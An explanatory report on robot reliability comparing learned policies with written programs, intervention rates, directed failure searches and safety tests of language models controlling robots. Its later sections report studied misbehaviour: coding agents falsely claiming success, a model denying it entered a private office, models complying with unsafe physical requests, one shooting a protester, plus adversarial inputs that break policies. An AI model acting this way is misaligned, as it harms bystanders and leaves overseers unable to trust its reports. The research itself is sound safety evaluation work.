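These times imply about 26 interventions an hour for Habilis-β and 78 for π0.5. The success rates imply the same numbers of failed attempts (26 out of 150 and 78 out of 97), so practically every failure needed a person. Habilis-β, the better of the two, would need help about 200 times in an eight-hour shift.

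Tommoro trained both models on about ten hours of continuous demonstrations of the task, but its own model, Habilis-β, had also learned from a large collection of unstructured recordings in which people moved objects around by remote control. Those recordings gave Habilis-β an advantage because they included regrasping and small corrections, which are useful when a scene becomes untidy. The result may therefore be due more to the training data than to the model's design.

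MTBI also has a weakness, because a slow robot can score well on it. If Habilis-β worked at half the speed with the same success rate, it would fail half as often per hour and its MTBI would double. In simulation, where it completed 573 tasks an hour, its success rate was 78.5%, not far below the physical result, but its MTBI was only 39.2 seconds. To account for speed, Tommoro plots MTBI against tasks per hour.

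For safety, the larger problem is that MTBI counts all interventions equally. K rises by one whether a robot works too slowly and runs out of time or an operator stops it just before it hits someone. Reporting emergency stops separately would take no extra effort and would give a buyer much more information about the danger.

### Why the last few percent come slowly

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car maker, raised a robot's success rate at inserting nuts from 90.2% to 98% in about four months, which cut the failure rate by about four-fifths. If Xiaomi could keep cutting failures at that pace, it would reach one failure in 10,000 attempts after about another 13 months.

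The pace of improvement will probably slow, because developers improve a policy largely by finding out where it fails and training it on similar cases, and a better policy fails less often. At a 90.2% success rate, a station that makes 1,000 insertions a day would record 98 failures a day. At 98% it would record 20 a day, and at 99.99% one every ten days, so collecting 100 failures would take almost three years.

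The remaining failures are also likely to have less in common. If half of the early failures share a cause, such as glare on the nut, one batch of new demonstrations can remove that half. Later failures may each need their own fix. Fixes also get harder to check. By the conventional test described earlier, showing that a policy has improved from 98% to 99% takes about 2,300 trials of each version.

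Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, says in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* that robots learn much less efficiently than humans, who adjust after one or two mistakes. For example, a worker who drops a nut because it is oily will probably wipe the next one, while a robot may repeat the error until its developers have collected enough examples of oily nuts to retrain its policy.

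Simulation can supply some of the missing failures. According to Le Fil Robotique, DeepMind uses Gemini 4 Argon to build digital copies of scenes from real videos, run thousands of simulated trials in them, study the failures and suggest corrections. A thousand simulated robots can encounter a rare event much sooner than one real robot can. But they will only encounter events that the simulator can produce, and a simulator may leave out details such as an oily nut.

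How much the last few percent matter depends on the job. After the Mercedes-Benz pilot, 智东西 quoted an online commenter who argued that on an assembly line the remaining 4% of errors is the crucial part. A robot that fails on 4% of 1,000 brackets a day leaves 40 for someone else to handle. This may be tolerable if the robot detects its mistakes, but expensive if the wrong bracket reaches a car.

### Harm in the trial records

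The published results show how often robots finished their tasks, but include hardly anything about whether the robots endangered anyone. They don't separate failures that caused harm from those that only left a task unfinished, or unsafe successes from safe ones.

If nobody was injured during GEN-1's 1,800 block packings, the upper bound on the injury rate would be 0.17% per packing, or up to 17 injuries a day for a robot that packs 10,000 blocks a day. If an hour-long run like Tommoro's had no injuries, the upper bound would be about three injuries per hour. Nobody thinks these robots are that dangerous, but the evidence for that has to come from something other than the injury counts in these trials, such as the low force of the motors or the distance between the robot and its operators.

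That distance affects what the trials can establish. If everyone stood behind a barrier during the 1,800 packings, the run provides no evidence about how the robot behaves near people. A useful record would include exposure hours, the time people spent within the robot's reach. If someone is within reach for 1% of a thousand hours of operation, that is ten hours of exposure.

DeepMind has published one result involving people. Le Fil Robotique reports that having the model reason about safety as it worked increased the number of tasks completed near people by 43%, and near obstacles by 33%. This is useful because a robot that stops whenever someone walks past will complete few tasks. But the number of completed tasks doesn't measure danger, and the same change could raise or lower the number of times the robot touches someone.

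Near misses would provide evidence much sooner than injuries, because they should happen more often. Testers could record every time the arm came within 5 cm of a person, every unplanned contact and every emergency stop, along with the arm's speed. Without such a log, a trial in which the gripper stops 2 cm from someone's hand and then packs the block counts only as a success.

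## Written programs and learned policies compared on the same tasks

A few experiments have tested a written program and a learned policy on the same robot and task, which removes many of the differences that make published success rates hard to compare. Programs have mostly performed better where engineers already know a formula that works, while learned policies have performed better at walking over uneven ground. Results for handling objects are mixed, partly because language models can now write the programs.

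### Scripts against reinforcement learning

In 2018, when most of reinforcement learning's successes were in simulation, Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues at the robotics company Kindred tested it on physical robots. Their paper, *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots*, describes six tasks on three commercial machines. An industrial arm had to bring its fingertip to a random target, using two joints in one task and six in another. A single motor had to turn to a given angle or follow a moving one. A small wheeled robot, a hobbyist version of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had to drive forward without hitting walls or dock at a charging station. The researchers tried four learning algorithms in more than 450 experiments, taking over 950 hours of robot time.

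They also wrote scripts for comparison. The arm's script was little more than one built-in command that moves the joints to given angles in two seconds. The motor's script was a PID controller, a standard formula that corrects for the current error, its running total and its rate of change. The scripts outperformed the learned policies overall, and by a large margin on some tasks.

The learned policies were more competitive at docking, which is hard to script because the robot has to approach the station squarely and slow down before touching it. One algorithm learned to dock quite often, though its movements weren't smooth. That result comes from only two training runs. The robot also has a built-in, programmed docking routine, which the researchers used to reset it between attempts.

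The comparison favoured the scripts in some ways. The arm's script started with joint angles that reach the target, while the learning algorithms had to discover how moving each joint changes the distance to the target. This is a real advantage of programming, since engineers know the arm's geometry. But the researchers also capped the motor current at 50 or 100 milliamps for the learned policies and not for the script, a difference unrelated to whether a controller is programmed or learned.

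Learning also took far more tuning. Each algorithm has settings such as step size and network size, and Mahmood and colleagues tried 30 random combinations per algorithm on two of the tasks. Some combinations produced good behaviour and others led to no learning. One algorithm explored so aggressively that the motors often overheated. On the other hand, one of the wheeled robots had two dead wall sensors, which didn't seem to affect its learning, whereas a script that relied on those sensors would have driven into the wall.

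### The falls of 2015

Engineers have no ready formula for walking on two legs. In June 2015, 23 teams competed in the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US Defense Department contest in which robots had to turn a valve, climb steps and open a door at a mock disaster site. *DARPA Challenge Robots Slowly Move Toward Better Disaster Recovery* (Neely, 2015) reported dozens of falls in two days. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, a couple of robots completed the course, while others grasped empty air, walked into walls or fell over.

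Most teams had engineered their walking controllers by hand, so the falls show that readable code can still fail often. They don't show whether learned controllers would have done better, because hardly any existed yet for such robots. The controllers also didn't cause every fall. People operated the robots remotely for part of the course, and ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* lists avoiding and surviving operator errors among the needs of real-world robots.

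*No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes how the team kept its robot upright. The controller checked for signs of a coming catastrophe, and when it found them, it stopped the current behaviour and let a remote operator take over. Such a check is easier to add to a model-based controller, which already calculates quantities like the position of the robot's centre of mass.

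The engineers also noticed that their robots never steadied themselves on a railing or a wall, as a person would. ASME quotes them as explaining that extra contacts make a task mechanically easier "but algorithmically more complicated". This difficulty with contact is one of the main reasons learned policies later did so well at walking.

### Why learning won at walking

The standard hand-engineered method for legged robots is model predictive control (MPC). Many times a second, the controller uses a model of the robot to predict the short-term results of different commands. It chooses the best sequence within limits set by engineers, carries out the first part, and plans again. Boston Dynamics has historically used MPC for its legged robots, according to its article *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*. These include the four-legged Spot, which had walked more than 250,000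 km in total by the time the article was published. The company calls such systems "intuitive, debuggable" and says they work well when the model behaves like the physical robot and engineers can express the goals as objectives and constraints.

Feet make both conditions hard to meet. Each of a robot's four feet is either on the ground or off it, which gives 16 combinations. A planner looking ten steps ahead would have about a trillion sequences to choose from. Engineers usually avoid the problem by fixing the order of footfalls themselves, but *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) points out that hand-designed gaits don't scale to complicated situations. A learned policy can output joint commands without choosing contacts, since the footfalls follow from the joint movements. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) notes that most leading reinforcement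 learning methods do this.

Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of falls, which simulators made practical. *CTBC* (2025) dates the approach to 2019, when Hwangbo and colleagues trained a policy that takes a desired speed and outputs joint positions. Another group's policy then enabled the two-legged robot Cassie to climb real stairs without a camera. A third group trained a walking policy in 20 minutes, and it worked on a physical robot without further training. A simulator running 4,000 copies of a robot at normal speed would produce almost eight weeks of walking practice in that time. A single training run on Kindred's robot arm took about three hours.

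To prepare a policy for the real robot, developers randomly vary the simulator's friction, weights and delays during training, hoping that the real values fall within the ranges covered. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that this produces conservative policies, which give up some performance to cope with the whole range.

*Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (Kim, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) compares a learned planner with an MPC planner from the same laboratory on a simulated Cassie. Both planners choose where the next foot should land. The learned planner reads a height map of the ground, and a hand-written controller moves the joints to carry out the step. The researchers trained two versions of the learned planner. One receives a four-number summary of the robot's balance, and the other also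 receives its joint angles. They ran 200 episodes of 15 seconds on each terrain at each of three friction levels. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot fell, averaged over friction.

| Terrain | MPC | Learned, balance only | Learned, with joint angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up stairs | 34% | 13% | 8% |
| Down stairs | 25% | 6% | 9% |
| Up a slope | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Down a slope | 39% | 6% | 1% |

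Much of the difference on the downward slope comes from slippery ground. MPC fell in 95% of episodes at the lowest friction and 3.5% at the highest. The learned planners had been trained on similar stairs and slopes with an even wider range of friction, so the tests measured how they handle conditions their developers had anticipated.

Kim and colleagues also counted hard collisions, in which a foot struck the terrain with more than 1,000 newtons. The robot averaged 0.48 per episode with MPC and 0.11 with the better learned planner. It fell within two seconds after 53% of these collisions under MPC, compared with 28% under the learned planner, even though nobody had written the learned planner a rule for recovery.

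A robot using the better learned planner would still be dangerous to follow up a staircase. Averaged over all four terrains, it fell in 4.4% of 15-second episodes, or about 11 falls per hour of walking. With MPC, it would fall about 60 times per hour.

The physical Cassie did worse than the simulation suggested. It walked on flat ground indoors and outdoors, but on outdoor stairs it climbed at most four steps before failing when it used one learned planner, and at most two when it used the other. The researchers found that on the physical robot, the learned planner chose footsteps that the joint controller couldn't follow accurately, and that MPC's were easier to follow. They don't report fall rates for MPC on the physical robot, so MPC's large disadvantage has been shown only in simulation.

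Training also produced a habit nobody intended. Until the researchers added a penalty for collisions, the simulated Cassie felt for each step with its toe before climbing. This worked in simulation but caused failures on the hardware. A written controller would have included toe-probing only if someone had programmed it. With the learned policy, the engineers had to notice the habit, guess which change to the reward would discourage it, and train again.

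Some robots combine learning with the older method, model predictive control (MPC). Spot's release 4.0 does this, and Boston Dynamics' *Reinforcement Learning with Spot* credits the combination with making the robot more stable in the most difficult surroundings. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* describes another combination, tested on robots weighing 50 to 120 kg. The robots developed irregular stepping patterns instead of a fixed gait, and the system moved from simulation to hardware without randomised training. Such combinations keep some of MPC's explicit limits while leaving decisions about contact to a learned component.

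### Programs that a language model writes and revises

Until recently, engineers wrote nearly all readable robot controllers, but language models can now write them too. In an approach called Code as Policies, a language model writes a program that calls ready-made functions for finding objects and moving the arm. The program's rules are as explicit as an engineer's, but perhaps no person has read them.

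*ACE-CaP-0* (November 2026) tests the approach on a physical robot with two arms and three cameras. A coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5, receives an instruction, views of the workspace and access to the robot's functions. It writes a program that specifies the order of actions, the geometry, the motion parameters and the gripper commands. Then it runs the program on the robot, inspects the result and revises the code. When it gets stuck, it can ask a person to guide the robot's arms through the task or build a simulation to compare possible changes. People may tidy the scene at most ten times per task, not counting demonstrations.

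The researchers then freeze the program. The robot still uses its cameras to calculate positions from the scene, but the language model no longer takes part and the decision rules can't change. They test each frozen program in 30 trials.

| Task | Successes in 30 trials | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a charger | 30 | 1.65 |
| Putting chicken pieces on a plate | 29 | 1.12 |
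| Nesting cups | 28 | 1.58 |
| Turning a parcel | 28 | 0.97 |
| Uncapping a bottle | 27 | 2.23 |
| Putting flowers in a vase | 27 | 1.37 |
| Packing a pair of shoes | 27 | 2.27 |
| Packing bread | 25 | 1.93 |

In total, the programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, or 92.1%. The charger program never failed, but the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 9.5%. The trials included no learned policy, so they show that written programs can handle such tasks on a real robot, but not that they do so better than a VLA.

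Most of the experiment's evidence about failure comes from six ways of developing the charger program. The agent did much better when it could ask for help as problems came up than when it received all the help at the start.

| Help available to the agent | Success in 30 trials |
|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 60% |
| Advice and videos of a person's hands on request | 73% |
| Advice and robot demonstrations on request | 87% |
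| Advice and robot demonstrations, all at the start | 53% |
| Robot demonstrations at the start, then development in simulation | 0% |
| Advice, robot demonstrations and simulation on request | 100% |

The agent that worked in simulation refined its program over ten rounds, but on the real robot the program never got past grasping the plug. The researchers noticed that the simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and that the simulated depth camera lacked the real camera's blind spots at close range. The code probably relied on measurements that the real camera couldn't supply. Learned policies have the same problem when they move from simulation to hardware, so a readable controller is still subject to distribution shift.

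Each row of the table comes from a single development run. Another run with the same help might produce a better or worse program, and 30 trials of one program can't show how much programs from different runs would vary.

### Human programmers, language models and VLAs

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, compared programs written by people with programs written by language models, both using the same functions. Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots, wrote scripts for seven simulated tasks such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. They debugged the scripts until they succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. Twelve language models each had to write a program in one attempt, and none matched the human scripts over 100 trials per task.

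The models did better when people had packaged more of the work into ready-made functions, such as a single command for grasping an object, than when the models had to combine basic functions for locating points in an image and calculating joint angles. Part of a program's success may therefore be due to the engineers who wrote the functions it calls.

The human programmers had an advantage because they could revise their work. Fu and colleagues therefore built CaP-Agent0, a system that lets models write code in several rounds, describes in words how the scene has changed after each round, and reuses functions from earlier successes. It matched or beat the human scripts on four of the seven tasks. Its models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

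The researchers also compared the same system with three VLAs on 30 simulated tabletop tasks. They swapped the starting positions of objects in half of the comparison and changed the instruction in the other half, for instance from putting a moka pot on the stove to putting a frying pan there.

| Controller | Objects swapped | Instruction changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
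| π0.5 | 25% | 0.7% |
| CaP-Agent0 | 20% | 16% |

None of these rates would be acceptable in a factory. π0.5 did slightly better when objects moved, but almost always failed when asked for a different object. A new instruction mainly changes which object a written program looks for, whereas a VLA must have learned to connect the words with its movements, and these policies had trained on other instructions.

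CaP-Agent0 also controlled a simulated wheeled humanoid that had to find an object and pick it up. It picked up a radio in 56% of 25 trials, compared with 36% for a human-written program. Both picked up a drinks can in 72% of trials. The 20-point difference on the radio is less than 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The human-written program often failed because the robot drove so close to the radio that it lost sight of it, whereas CaP-Agent0 backed off for a better view.

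In another experiment, Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a small language model better at writing robot programs. They then ran the finished programs on a physical arm for 25 trials of each task.

| Author of the program | Lifting a cube | Stacking cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 92% | 84% |
| Small model before training | 24% | 12% |
| Small model after training | 84% | 76% |

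Here a language model learns by trial and error to write the robot's program. Training adjusts the model's weights, but the robot still runs code that an engineer can read. The researchers trained the model with exact object positions from the simulator, because perception errors can make a correct program fail and so teach the model to avoid it.

The failures look different when the language model must also interpret the camera images. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents had ordinary camera images but no depth camera and no separate network for finding objects. They made 675 attempts at 25 simulated two-armed tasks, and 184 succeeded. The weakest agent succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts and the strongest, GPT-6 Astra, in 73.3%. Lyu and colleagues sorted the 491 failures by the earliest stage at which the evidence showed a problem.

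| Stage | Failures |
|---|---|
| No confirmed arrival at the right place | 280 |
| Arrived, but no confirmed control of the object | 77 |
| Started the operation, but didn't complete it or lost the result | 122 |
| Failed only a final condition on the gripper | 6 |
| Unclear | 6 |

In more than half of the failures, the robot did not get to the right place. Stronger agents got there more often, and most of their failures came later, when the object slipped or ended up slightly out of position. A robot could complete every motion its program commanded and still fail, so an engineer who checked only that the code ran without errors would miss these cases.

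The agents sometimes missed failures too. Each was supposed to report at the end of an attempt whether it had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 with one set of supporting software and 11 of 41 with another. On a production line, a false report of success lets the fault pass to the next station.

### When models choose how to control the robot

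In July 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, compared several ways of connecting a language model to a robot. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), models chose each movement directly, wrote a controller in Python, trained a policy by reinforcement learning, or gave instructions to a pretrained policy.

The models wrote Python controllers and trained policies for the same three simple simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing TwinFlipper, a new pinball-like game that could not have been in their training data. Nearly all of them got worse results from the trained policies than from the controllers. The main exception was on TwinFlipper, where only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy.

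This agrees with Kindred's result from eight years earlier, but it also depends on how well the model can train a policy. The model has to define the practice environment, choose a reward and wait through long training runs, and a mistake in any of these spoils the result. A specialist might have trained better policies for the same tasks.

Written controllers had limited success with legged robots. The better ones kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the researchers needed to establish that it was stable. No model got a simulated humanoid up from the floor, whether by controlling it directly, writing code or training a policy in four hours. When given a pretrained walking policy, models could steer the four-legged robot through simple navigation tasks.

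Pretrained policies made an even larger difference in manipulation. On simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, models that chose each movement themselves succeeded 0% to 5.5% of the time. A VLA called MolmoAct did far better on its own, but it completed none of three new tasks that the researchers made from familiar scenes.

These manipulation results come from direct control, in which the language model picks one movement after another without writing a program, so they aren't evidence against written programs. The ACE-CaP-0 agent, by contrast, could test and revise a program before it was scored. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce fewer than one, so the researchers paused the simulator while a model generated its next command. A finished Python controller has no such delay.

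Performance on the manipulation test depends heavily on locating objects. The researchers gave models a marker that they could move over the camera image to read the object and distance at that point. On a set of ten tasks, this raised the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from 6% to 32%.

### What readable code restores

Readable code helps people control a robot mainly by making faults easier to find and fix. In the case of the charger program that never grasped the plug, an engineer can log the depth reading, see that it is missing at close range, and find the line that uses it. The engineer might then change the program to measure the distance from further away and store it. The code for inserting the plug doesn't change, so its earlier trials still provide some evidence that it works, as long as the new grasp holds the plug in the same way. When engineers retrain a VLA,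 its earlier trials lose their value as evidence.

Engineers can also limit some of what the program does without reading all of it, because every movement in these systems goes through a function that people wrote. If that function rejects any target outside a marked box and caps the speed, a program that moves the arm only through that function cannot break those limits, however badly the language model wrote the program. The functions in *CodeActionBench* already reject a movement when the planner finds no path, and stop one that stalls.

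None of this covers what the robot sees. In *CaP-X*, the programs call one network, SAM 3, to outline an object that the code describes in words, and another, Molmo 2, to point at things in the image. Suppose a program describes a charger, but SAM 3 outlines the hand of someone reaching for it. The program then calculates a valid grasp for the hand. A reviewer who read the whole program would find nothing wrong, because each line does what it should.

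Engineers can still test the network separately, because it returns an explicit outline. If it finds the charger correctly in all of 1,000 independent, representative images, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 0.3%. Collecting 1,000 labelled images takes much less work than running 1,000 robot trials. The bound doesn't apply to unfamiliar rooms, but engineers can add pictures from a new room without changing the rest of the program.

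A program's readability helps engineers find faults only if they read the code. *ACE-CaP-0* judged its programs by whether the robot completed the task, and the coding agent revised them until they worked. Such a program may contain a branch for a stuck bottle cap that never ran in the 30 trials. If that branch makes the gripper twist harder without a limit, the success rate won't reveal it. Engineers could record which lines ran during testing and review the others first. But the agent took under three hours to develop the best charger program, and a company that can get new programs this quickly may be tempted to skip a careful review.

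When the code is written also matters. An ACE-CaP-0 program is finished before the robot starts the task, so engineers can review it, test it and install the same file on many robots. CaP-Agent0 writes new code during each attempt, in response to what has just happened. That helped it recover when it knocked over a drinks can, but no one can review the code in advance, and it may run a different program on the next attempt.

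## Tests and attacks that look for failures

Ordinary trials test a robot under whatever conditions happen to occur, so they seldom include the rare combination that makes it fail. Suppose the factory arm drops a part only when the part is unusually heavy (1 in 100), oily (1 in 100) and at the edge of the belt (1 in 10). If these conditions are independent, they occur together once in 100,000 moves, or about once every ten days. A test of 1,000 ordinary moves has only a 1% chance of including a part that meets all three.

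A tester who suspects that the robot fails on heavy, oily parts at the edge of the belt can put one there and see the failure on the first attempt. But usually nobody knows in advance which conditions matter, and eight conditions with five settings each make 390,625 combinations. In a directed search, engineers describe the conditions as numerical parameters, spread some trials across their ranges, estimate where failure becomes likely, and run more trials there.

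### Searching near the edge of failure

In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) tried this on a simulated pick-and-place task with eight parameters: the object's friction, mass, size, shape, balance and placement, the error in the arm's joint positions, and the number of obstacles. The controller was a hand-written script, but engineers could also use the search on a learned policy, because it relies only on whether each run succeeded.

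Kim began with 10,000 runs on one robot arm, the Franka Panda, spread evenly over the parameter ranges. The arm succeeded in 33.3% of them. A computer then divided each continuous parameter's range into ten slices and looked for slices with a success rate between 30% and 70%. Runs in these slices show where success turns into failure. Kim did another 10,000 runs within the narrower ranges, including extra runs for slippery, heavy objects, where the success rate fell most steeply. These 20,000 runs, and 10,000 more on a second arm, took under 14 hours on one graphics card.

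From the Panda's results, Kim derived a formula for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

The fitted model predicts that the arm will succeed half the time with a 0.1 kg object at a friction coefficient of 0.43, and with a 1 kg object at 0.82. Kim's text gives 0.62 for the 1 kg object, but the model predicts only 39% success at that value. Kim proposes turning thresholds like these into operating limits, but a limit at which the arm fails half the time is far too loose for a factory. Even with the lightest objects and the highest friction tested, the model predicts only about 95% success.

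The second round of trials slightly improved Kim's predictions. Given one failed run and one successful run, the risk model rated the failed run as riskier 75.4% of the time when fitted to the first round, and 78.0% when fitted to both. Kim also reports 75.4% for 20,000 evenly spread runs, so it's unclear whether that figure comes from a separate experiment, and how much of the gain came from better-placed trials rather than more data.

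This experiment also mapped failures that were already common. The arm failed in 67% of the first 10,000 Panda runs and 36% of the second 10,000, so the search moved towards conditions where the arm did better. The experiment doesn't show that the method would find a failure that happens once in a million moves.

Researchers had used directed search on self-driving cars years earlier. Kim cites *Adaptive stress testing for autonomous vehicles*, a 2018 paper by Koren, Alsaif and colleagues. In adaptive stress testing, a program uses reinforcement learning to choose the events in a simulation, looking for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. For example, it might find a crash in which a pedestrian steps out just as a sensor reading is poor. If the program looked for any crash, it might return one in which a pedestrian sprints at 60 km/h, which would be little use to the car's developers.

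### From found failures to a failure rate

A directed search deliberately includes too many difficult cases, so the share of runs that fail is not the failure rate in use. Engineers can correct for this if they know how often each condition occurs. They give every trial a weight:

weight = frequency of the condition in use / frequency of the condition in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed trials, divided by the total number of trials.

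Suppose 1 part in 1,000 is oily, and testers make half of their 1,000 trials oily. Each oily trial has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each dry one has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the arm drops 50 oily parts and no dry ones, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary testing would need about 500,000 trials to produce 50 failures.

However, a single dropped dry part would raise the estimate 21-fold, to about 1 in 480. By the 3/n rule, 500 dry trials without a failure show only that the arm drops fewer than 0.6% of dry parts. The tests give a quite precise failure rate for the danger targeted in the search, but the uncertainty about everything else is much larger.

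The weights also have to be right. If 1 part in 100 is oily, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. A factory can count its oily parts, but nobody knows how often a child leaves a toy on a stove. Kim's success rates are not weighted this way, so they reflect the mix of conditions in the test, not the mix in any particular factory.

### When the search finds nothing

A search can easily miss a small region of failure. Suppose an arm fails only when each of five parameters falls within a particular tenth of its range. Those failures occupy 1/100,000 of the space, so 10,000 evenly spread runs have about a 90% chance of missing them all. A second round of runs wouldn't help much, because the first would have given no clue to where the failures are.

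The search is also limited to the parameters that someone included. A simulator with no setting for loose cables or glare from a window will never produce a failure caused by either. An unsuccessful search rules out failures only in the runs that were tested, whereas a proof rules them out throughout the region it covers. Engineers also can't apply the 3/n rule to those test runs, because the runs aren't a random sample of the robot's use.

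Engineers can test a search for failures by planting faults in a controller and counting how many the search finds. If it finds only three of ten, they know not to trust it. Finding all ten is encouraging, but the controller may still have faults that nobody would have thought to plant.

### Familiar tasks with something changed

LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, tests robots in scenes much like those in their training demonstrations. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the tests, for instance by moving objects or altering the task. According to Kim, models that had scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to nearly zero, which the paper attributed to memorised movements and layouts.

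The drop is smaller in a more recent test. In *RoboDuo*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the VLA π0.5 on both benchmarks, with 500 runs for each figure in this table.

| Task set | Standard LIBERO | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial arrangements | 99.4% | 63.6% | 60.6% |
| Different objects | 98.0% | 20.0% | 25.2% |
| Different goals | 98.0% | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Longer tasks | 93.6% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
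| Average | 97.25% | 33.8% | 30.3% |

π0.5 averaged 32.05% across the eight changed conditions. Training on a fifth set of demonstrations raised this average to 43.58%, but raised the standard benchmark score only from 97.25% to 98.30%. An engineer who looked only at the standard benchmark would have missed almost all of this improvement.

π0.5 scored only 10.75% in the official LIBERO-PRO results, partly because of how the benchmark gives instructions. Wang and colleagues explain that when a task changes, the official procedure still gives the robot the original instruction but scores it on the new task, so a robot that does exactly as asked fails. The same problem probably affects Fu and colleagues' comparison with written programs, described earlier, because their scores for π0.5 (25% with objects swapped and 0.7% with the instruction changed) match the official averages for the three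 shorter task sets. The 0.7% is therefore weak evidence that the VLA can't follow a new instruction.

A policy that works well in one simulator can fail completely in another. Kim trained a version of the VLA GR00T N1.6 that succeeded in 97.65% of runs on one LIBERO task set, then tested it on 68 industrial scenarios in a different simulator, where it failed every time. Six other VLAs also scored zero, while a hand-written script completed all 68. The VLAs failed even in the 20 scenarios with ordinary objects and lighting, which suggests a basic mismatch with the new simulator, perhaps in the camera images or the scale of the movements. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well VLAs would work after proper preparation for the new setting.

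The models that scored zero also differed in safety. SmolVLA hit something it shouldn't have in 66 of the 68 scenarios. The trained GR00T missed every object but had no collisions, so it would be much safer to stand beside.

### Safe in text, less safe in action

General-purpose language models can now control robots, but developers have mostly tested the models' safety in text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both in text and in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when they responded to text descriptions of the scenarios. They did much worse when they controlled the robot, often because they failed to understand the robot's surroundings.

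Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In another scenario, the robot entered a private office, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied this in 62 of 100 simulations despite knowing or suspecting that it had happened. Such denials make the robot harder to correct, because an engineer who relied on the model's account wouldn't know anything had gone wrong.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they caution that the results don't reflect real-world rates. As with the oily parts, turning the 30% into a rate for homes would require knowing how often similar situations arise there.

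*SayDo* (Alt, November 2026) found that the gap between a model's behavior in chat and its behavior when controlling a robot depends on the model. The tests paired harmless instructions with hazards in the scene. In one task, someone asks the robot to move a knife off a cutting board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. Across six models, the share of hazardous runs in which the model did the dangerous thing rose from 14% in chat to 47% with a simulated arm. Three models with publicly downloadable weights accounted for the increase, and one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The other three showed no measurable increase. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%, and two GPT models stayed at or below 10%.

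Alt's results also show that recognising a hazard isn't enough to prevent unsafe behaviour, since the model had flagged the danger before going ahead in 73% of the unsafe runs. Models that initially refused also gave in to a persistent operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat.

The GPT and Claude models looked less safe in tests on a physical robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave models five unsafe instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. Six models refused 72% of the time in text, but in only 18% of 612 trials when they controlled the position of a real gripper. One of the six, GPT-5.6 Sol, always refused in text but never did when it controlled the robot.

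The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Alt's models could call ready-made skills such as picking and pouring, while the models in the gripper trials had to direct the movement pose by pose. Sun and colleagues found in simulation that naming the objects for the models hardly changed how often they refused, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

Their transcripts show several causes of failure that would need different remedies. Most often, the model misidentified the object. Sometimes it identified the object but didn't predict what would happen. In 174 runs, models complied with the burner request without mentioning pressure, explosion or flammability, though they cited those hazards in text. In three other runs, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised a doll and stabbed it anyway, an instruction it had always refused in text. A better camera might reduce misidentification, but it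 wouldn't stop a model from acting when it has already interpreted the scene correctly.

Dangerous behaviour can also appear without a dangerous request. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models only to deliver a package with a simulated robot that carried a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs. Three other models never shot anyone, but 30 runs of one scene without a shooting still leave an upper bound of 9.5% on the shooting rate in that scene.

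### When someone chooses the conditions

All these failure rates depend on how often particular conditions occur, and an attacker can change that. Let p(x) be the frequency of a condition x, and s(x) the robot's success rate under it. The average success rate is

Σ p(x) × s(x)

An attacker looks for the x with the lowest s(x) and brings it about, however small p(x) is. Suppose a certain pattern on a box makes the factory arm swing at full speed, and the pattern turns up by chance once in 10 million moves, or about once in 1,000 days. Someone who prints the pattern and holds it in front of the camera can make the arm swing on every move, so the average success rate doesn't measure how the arm will behave under attack.

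An adversarial input is one that someone has designed to make a network fail. It may be an image, a spoken instruction or an object in the room. If a company's 1,000 robot arms all run a policy with the same weights, an input that makes one arm fail will probably work on the rest. An attacker could therefore make all the arms fail at about the same time, whereas chance failures would rarely affect many at once.

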